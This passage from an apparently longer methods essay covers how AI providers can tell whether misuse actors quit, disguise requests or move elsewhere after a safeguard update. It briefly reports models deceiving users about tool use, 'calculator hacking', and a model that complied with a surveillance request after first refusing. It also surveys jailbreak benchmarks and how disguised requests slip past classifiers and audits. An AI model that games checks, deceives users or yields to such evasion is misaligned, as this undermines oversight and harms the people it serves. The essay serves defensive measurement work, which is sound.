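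Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts, instead of banning them one by one. It says it has high confidence that particular companies ran the distillation campaigns, but it publishes little of the evidence. Outsiders therefore have to trust that the activity took place and that Anthropic linked it to the right actor.

### How providers choose and report cases

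Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, and are not typical misuse. Actors who adapt are more likely to be notable than actors who give up. Suppose a safeguard blocks 1,000 actors, of whom 900 quit and 100 adapt. If the provider writes about 10 of those who adapted and 1 of those who quit, 10 of its 11 published cases will involve adaptation. Readers might conclude that about 90% of the blocked actors adapted, when only 10% did.

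Careless actors are also overrepresented in published cases. The developers of the biology platform used Claude to write the code that routed requests away from Claude, and the user linked to Chinese law enforcement discussed covert operations with ChatGPT. The Iranian group gave Gemini a script containing a web address and an encryption key from the group's attack system, and this information helped Google disrupt the wider campaign. Actors who keep such information private may adapt just as often but are much less likely to appear in a case report.

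Not every published case shows an actor adapting. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week for coding and research. Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create prohibited tools, and Google doesn't mention the group trying a new pretext for those requests. The group may have accepted the refusals and used Gemini only for permitted tasks, or it may have built the prohibited tools with another model.

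Providers also judge their own performance. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract Gemini's reasoning, and reports that Google recognised it in real time and "lowered the risk of this particular attack". The group doesn't state how many prompts succeeded before or after Google recognised the campaign. Anthropic's claim about the influenza researcher also reflects well on its own classifiers. Its biology cases support measures it recommends, such as giving the most capable models only to verified users and keeping data long enough to detect misuse.

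The reports may still be accurate, and some of their findings embarrass the companies that published them. Anthropic disclosed that the biology platform's operator returned within days of a ban. It also described a surveillance case in which Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting. A company has little reason to invent such failures, so its accounts of them are more credible than its accounts of successes, at least until outsiders can examine the logs.

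Actors' written accounts of themselves can also be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot prove or disprove all of the claims made by the user linked to Chinese law enforcement. Status reports may exaggerate a unit's achievements to impress superiors. If Zhipu's employees were explaining their choice of model to a manager, strong safeguards would also have been a convenient excuse for poor results. Investigators can check claims about a public hashtag much more easily than claims about someone's motives.

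Case reports contain little about actors who left completely. Zhipu continued to use Opus 4.6, the biology platform's developers still wrote code with Claude, and the influence operator came back to ChatGPT to edit a report. Their providers learned about the displacement because it was only partial. Someone who moves all his work to an open model on his own computer leaves his former provider nothing more to investigate, so the published cases show that displacement happens without setting an upper limit on how much there is.

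## Study designs for a live safeguard update

Case reports depend on the traces actors happen to leave, but a provider planning a safeguard update can choose in advance what to record and which accounts to include. In the earlier example, exit, disguise, displacement or a measurement change could have caused the drop from 600 to 270 blocks. No single study design distinguishes all four causes, but several used together could.

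### Replaying old prompts

In a fixed replay, the provider saves a set of prompts before the update and runs the same set through the old and new safeguards. The saved prompts can't change in response to the update, so a change in the results must come from the safeguard, as long as the model's settings and the method of judging answers stay the same. Answers vary from run to run, so the provider should also repeat each prompt several times. Shen and colleagues used this design to test three versions of GPT-3.5.

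*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024; later renamed JailbreakRadar) reports a longer series of tests, in which the researchers tried a range of jailbreak methods on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On February 16, 2024, OpenAI made the name "GPT-3.5" refer to a newer version of the model, and every method except PAIR became less successful. Prompts written by people largely stopped working. GPT-4 stayed on the same version, and only two methods became less successful on it, both slightly. This comparison strengthens the evidence that the update caused the drop, because a change in how the researchers judged answers would probably have affected both models.

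PAIR may have held up because a second language model rewrites its prompt after seeing a score for each answer, so the prompt isn't fixed. Two other methods that generate their own prompts were also fairly stable. Chu and colleagues don't make clear whether these methods wrote new prompts for each fortnightly test. If they did, the gap in success between the fixed and the rewritten prompts gives a rough idea of how much an attacker could regain by adapting. If they reused old prompts, the stable results show only that the update failed to stop those prompts.

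The judge can also distort a replay. Chu and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide whether each jailbreak had worked, and its labels matched those of human annotators for about 95% of 640 answers. *JailMeter* tried their judging method on a different set of answers and found that fewer than a quarter of the "successes" were real, because the method tended to accept any answer that sounded willing. This error doesn't always cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. If an update turns willing but useless answers into refusals, the success rate will fall even though attackers have lost no useful help.

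The choice of prompts can also bias a replay. If the provider replays only prompts that the old classifier blocked, the old classifier scores 100% and the new one can't do better. A replay can overstate the new classifier's performance if developers trained it on similar prompts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier at the security company Sangfor that retrains on about 4,000 synthetic examples of each new threat, generated from at least 30 original examples. Replaying those original examples would mainly show whether the training had worked.

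A provider can account for changes in users' behavior by replaying recent conversations as well as old ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They kept the opening of each conversation and had a different model write the next reply. They wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave, for instance by deceiving users about its use of tools, and didn't study misuse actors. But their method for tracing errors would suit a safeguard update.

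They ran GPT-5.4 on openings from the period when people were using GPT-5.2, and again on openings from its own period. The model and the test environment were the same, so any difference came from what users had typed. They then compared the second result with GPT-5.4's actual rate of misbehaviour to measure the error from the replay itself. The change in openings alone would have put their predictions off by a factor of about 2.5 at most, and the replay caused the largest errors. For one form of cheating, "calculator hacking", they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. A provider that overlooked replay error could mistake it for a twentyfold change in its users' behaviour.

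Outsiders can run a weaker version with public data. OpenAI had five of its models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, but it cautions that old, voluntarily shared chats may not reveal the same failures as current private ones.

### Running two classifiers on the same traffic

In parallel scoring, the provider runs the old and new classifiers on the same live requests but lets only one of them block anything. The new classifier runs silently for a month before the update, and the old one runs silently for a month afterwards. In the four worlds, the classifiers would flag these numbers of attempts:

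| World | Old classifier, before | New classifier, before | Old classifier, after | New classifier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit, disguise or displacement | 600 | 675 | 240 | 270 |
| Measurement change | 600 | 270 | 600 | 270 |

The provider's official count falls from 600 to 270 in both rows. In the first row, each classifier's count falls by 60%, which matches the fall in plain attempts from 750 to 300. In the second row, neither classifier's count changes, and the official count falls only because of the switch from one classifier to the other.

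The comparison assumes that a silent classifier receives the same requests it would receive if it were live. Blocking a request breaks this assumption because it changes the rest of the conversation, for example by prompting the user to reword the request. The provider can reduce the problem by comparing only the first flagged message in each conversation.

Misuse actors can defeat parallel scoring with a disguise that both classifiers miss, which is why exit and disguise share a row in the table.

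Pinterest uses parallel scoring in an easier setting. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates every day what share of views go to prohibited content. A risk model helps choose which items to check, and the company runs the old and new versions together whenever it updates that model. The estimates have stayed level across these updates, with modest changes in their margins of error. The setting is easier because the risk score only guides the sampling, so users have nothing to react to when it changes.

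### Auditing unflagged conversations

To find attempts that both classifiers miss, reviewers have to read a random sample of the conversations that nobody flagged. If a share $p$ of the sample turns out to be misuse, and there are $N$ unflagged conversations in total, the classifier missed about $pN$ attempts. With $C$ standing for the attempts it caught, its recall is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{C}{C + pN}$$

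Suppose the provider has a million unflagged conversations a month and each attempt uses one conversation. Before the update, the classifier misses 400 attempts, so a random sample of 100,000 conversations should contain about 40 of them. A sample of the same size after the update should contain about 28 in the exit world and 73 in the disguise world. A rise from 40 to 73 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a fall from 40 to 28 could easily be. The audit could therefore reveal widespread disguise, but would give only weak evidence that the update had reduced successful misuse. With a sample of 10,000, the expected numbers would be 4, 2.8 and 7.3, too small to distinguish the worlds reliably.

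The required sample grows quickly as misuse becomes rarer. To estimate $p$ to within a relative error $e$, with 95% confidence, reviewers need about

$$n = \frac{3.84\,(1-p)}{p\,e^2}$$

conversations. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate that estimating a rate of one in 1,000 to within 20% takes 95,941 labels. By the same formula, a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 9.6 million.

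Reviewers can save effort by sampling more heavily where misuse is likely. Wei and colleagues used a classifier to sort Reddit comments into groups by apparent risk, sampled each group, and weighted the results by group size. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias the results. They estimated that the method would reduce the number of labels needed in six Reddit communities by 15% to 42%. Their estimates of the share of personal attacks that moderators removed ranged from about 10% in r/politics to 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits, because they counted every removed comment as a personal attack. They needed only a few thousand labels per community to reach their target precision, since between 1.5% and 7% of visible comments were attacks. Attempts to develop biological weapons are presumably far rarer, so they would probably require more labels.

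Pinterest also samples risky and widely viewed items more often, then weights each sampled item to correct for its chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues report that including the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

But disguising a request also lowers its risk score, and so its chance of being selected for the audit. Suppose each of the 700 disguised attempts in the disguise world has a one-in-1,000 chance of selection. The audit would find none of them in about half of all months, and in the other months each one it found would count as 1,000 attempts. The estimate would be right on average, but in the months when the audit found none, the most successful form of adaptation could look like a decline in misuse. The provider should therefore also select some conversations purely at random.

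Labelling errors matter more when misuse is rare. If a labeller recognises a share $r$ of real misuse and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless conversations, the measured rate is

$$p_{\text{measured}} = r\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

With 40 real cases in 100,000 conversations, a labeller that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would add about 100 false cases. When false positives become too common, Dobi and colleagues correct for them by solving the equation for $p$. The corrected estimate is sensitive to small errors in $f$. If $r$ is 0.9 and the true value of $f$ is 0.11% instead of the assumed 0.10%, the estimate rises from 40 cases to about 51. In this example, it would be simpler for people to recheck the roughly 136 conversations that the labeller flagged. That would not recover misuse the labeller missed, and an AI labeller may well miss the same disguises as the classifier.

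Privacy rules limit which conversations even a provider's own reviewers can read. At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from developers. If a safeguard audit had the same limits, a misuse actor could leave the audited group by changing a setting, and this would appear in the audit as a fall in misuse.

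Where a provider deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days, reviewers must also label the "before" sample within that period.

Pinterest doesn't use its audit labels to remove content or penalise users. An AI provider should keep its audit separate from enforcement too, just as the Chilean researchers kept their shoppers' reports from the government. But it would need exceptions for cases it could hardly ignore, such as a plan for a biological weapon.

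### Level and slope over time

Comparing one month before an update with one month after can miss a gradual response. An interrupted time series uses many weeks on each side and estimates two changes:

$$y_t = a + b\,t + c\,D_t + d\,(t-T)\,D_t + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the outcome in week $t$, $T$ is the week of the update, and $D_t$ is 0 before the update and 1 from then on. The trend before the update has level $a$ and weekly slope $b$. The update immediately changes the level by $c$ and changes the slope by $d$ for the weeks that follow, and $e_t$ is random error.

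Suppose 100 attempts a week get through before the update, 60 get through in the first week after it, and the number then rises by 4 a week. The level change is −40 and the slope change is +4. The average for the first four weeks is 66, so the update would look like a lasting success in a monthly comparison, even though the number would be back at 100 ten weeks after that first week. Either learning or a growing number of users could explain the rise.

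The design assumes that the old trend would have continued without the update. Misuse actors who know the date in advance can break that assumption by hurrying to finish their work before the update, which raises the earlier numbers, lowers the later ones and exaggerates the fall. The provider's timing can also break it. Sangfor starts an update when it finds a new threat, so some improvement might have followed anyway, just as traffic deaths might have fallen anyway after Connecticut's record year.

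Frequent updates make the series harder to interpret. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's system dealt with 14 new threats in two months and took 16 to 24 hours to adapt to each. If each threat led to its own update, updates came roughly every four days, too often for a weekly total to isolate the effect of any one. A separate series for each kind of threat would help.

The analyst also has to know how much the numbers vary in ordinary weeks. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than they changed when a new model replaced it, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time. Under a planning rule from Dobi and colleagues, if each daily estimate has a margin of error of 20%, a comparison of two weeks has an 80% chance of detecting a sudden change of about 15%. This is a best case,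 because it assumes that errors on different days are unrelated.

### Giving the update to some accounts first

A provider can control for general trends by updating the safeguard for only some accounts. Companies already release software in stages for other reasons. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper on the reliability of business AI, describes a "canary" release, in which a new version handles perhaps 10% of live traffic while the old version handles the rest.

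A provider studying misuse actors should randomize by account rather than by request. If it randomly sent 10% of requests to the new classifier, an actor could resend a request that the new classifier had screened and have a 90% chance of reaching the old one.

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among the other accounts from the change among the updated accounts:

$$(U_1 - U_0) - (O_1 - O_0)$$

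$U$ stands for attempts from updated accounts and $O$ for attempts from the others, with 0 for before the update and 1 for after. The method assumes both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update, which random assignment makes plausible. It also assumes the update doesn't affect accounts that didn't receive it. Statisticians call violations of this second assumption interference.

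Suppose each group makes 500 attempts a month, and a seasonal dip would reduce both to 450 without the update. The update reduces attempts from the updated accounts by another 150. In one version, those 150 attempts leave the service, and in the other, 100 of them move to accounts without the update.

| | Before | After, nobody changes accounts | After, 100 attempts move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated accounts | 500 | 300 | 300 |
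| Other accounts | 500 | 450 | 550 |
| Difference-in-differences | | −150 | −250 |
| True effect on total attempts | | −150 | −50 |

When attempts move from the updated accounts to the others, the method counts them twice, as a loss for the first group and a gain for the second. The estimated reduction is then five times the true one. This could easily happen, since an actor with many accounts will probably have some in each group. An operation like Alibaba's, with nearly 5,000 accounts in one pool, would have about 2,500 in each.

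Sharing between the groups causes the opposite error. If actors with updated accounts find a disguise and post it on a forum, the other group may start using it too. Both groups then change in the same way, and the comparison between them shows little or no effect.

To reduce interference, the provider can link related accounts and assign each cluster of accounts, or each country, to a single group. This makes the estimate less precise because there are fewer units to compare, and actors may still have accounts that the provider hasn't linked. The provider can also test for interference by updating 10% of accounts in some countries and 90% in others. If actors move between accounts, the accounts without the update should gain more attempts in countries where most accounts have it. In a staggered rollout, where each country receives the update on a different date, the change in attempts should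 start on a different date in each country.

The provider has to measure misuse attempts the same way in both groups, for example with a random audit. Blocks can't serve as the outcome because the two groups have different classifiers.

An AI provider may also be unwilling to leave half of its accounts with a weaker safeguard against biological weapons, but it could use one classifier for everyone and randomise what happens when it flags a request. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), a paper on social network abuse, describes "soft" responses such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated scripts) as an alternative to a full block. An AI provider might show some blocked users a detailed explanation and others a brief notice. If those who saw the detailed explanation later got past the classifier on a larger share of their attempts than the others did, they had probably learned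 from it. A measurement change could not explain the difference, since detection would be the same for both groups.

### Patterns that favour adaptation

Without a randomised study, a provider has to infer from the pattern of outcomes whether misuse actors have adapted. Four patterns are evidence of adaptation, but each could also have another explanation.

| Pattern | Why it favours adaptation | Rival explanation |
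|---|---|---|
| The change starts soon after the update | Actors are responding to something they have just encountered | The provider released a new model in the same week |
| Only the affected category changes | A general trend would affect other categories too | The new classifier assigns the same requests to a different category |
| A substitute rises by about as much as the original falls | The missing attempts have reappeared in another form | Some actors quit while unrelated newcomers arrived |
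| The change reverses when the provider relaxes the safeguard | The response ends when its cause does | Recall returns to its old level and behaviour never changed |

A provider can test some of these rival explanations. It can run the old classifier on the new traffic to see whether only the category names have changed. It can also check whether the accounts that stopped making plain requests started making disguised ones, though this will miss actors who open new accounts. A reversal is good evidence only if attempts rebound in an audit as well as in the block count.

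The absence of a pattern can also be misleading. Actors who have learned a disguise may keep using it after the provider relaxes the safeguard, because doing so takes no extra effort. Some may take weeks to find a way around an update, so a late change could still be due to adaptation.

An analyst also should not treat the four patterns as independent evidence, because a new model that attracts users with different interests could produce the first three at once.

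### Counts from other providers

To separate exit from displacement, a provider also needs counts from other companies. Companies could share weekly totals by category, either directly or through a trusted third party, without sharing conversations. They would have to define an attempt the same way, and the other companies' recall would have to stay steady or be known.

If 450 attempts move to a large competitor whose monthly total normally varies between 9,000 and 11,000, the increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A staggered rollout would help, because attempts at the competitor should rise first in the countries that received the update first. Matching accounts between companies would give more direct evidence, but it raises greater privacy concerns and fails when an actor registers with new details. No arrangement between companies would count attempts on open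 models that people run on their own computers.

### Predictions made in advance

After seeing the results, an analyst can usually find some explanation that fits. It is therefore better for the provider to write down what each explanation predicts before the update. In the running example, the predictions for the following month would be:

| World | Flags from the old classifier | Missed attempts, from the audit | Change at other providers |
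|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 240 | 280 | 0 |
| Disguise | 240 | 730 | 0 |
| Displacement | 240 | 280 | +450 |
| Measurement change | 600 | 730 | 0 |

All four worlds have 270 blocks, but each has a different combination of the other three numbers. Those three numbers can also show a mixture of responses. Suppose the old classifier flags 240 attempts, the audit implies 500 missed attempts, and other providers record 100 more than expected. Then 220 of the 450 missing plain attempts became disguised, 100 moved, and the remaining 130 ceased. This calculation assumes no newcomers arrived and nobody moved to an open model. Real estimates would have wide margins of error, so the provider should also state in advance how large a difference would count as support for each explanation.

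Because Williams and colleagues registered both of their hypotheses in advance, they could not quietly drop the one that failed. They fixed their GPT-5.4 predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the production figures, although the model was already out and they had improved their method since its release. Their forecasts beat those based on deliberately difficult test prompts, but the difference was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.047$). They had also predicted that their forecasts would beat an assumption of no change from the previous model, but the results did not support this.

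A limited search found no study of this kind, published by a provider or institute in 2025 or 2026, on how misuse actors respond to a safeguard update. Ming and colleagues followed a live classifier through six updates, but they evaluated it on prepared test prompts, which can't respond to an update. Williams and colleagues used a more similar method but studied the behaviour of models rather than misuse actors. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes gaps in the evidence on safeguards partly to how quickly companies develop and release models, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions and to collect systematic data on how well they work.
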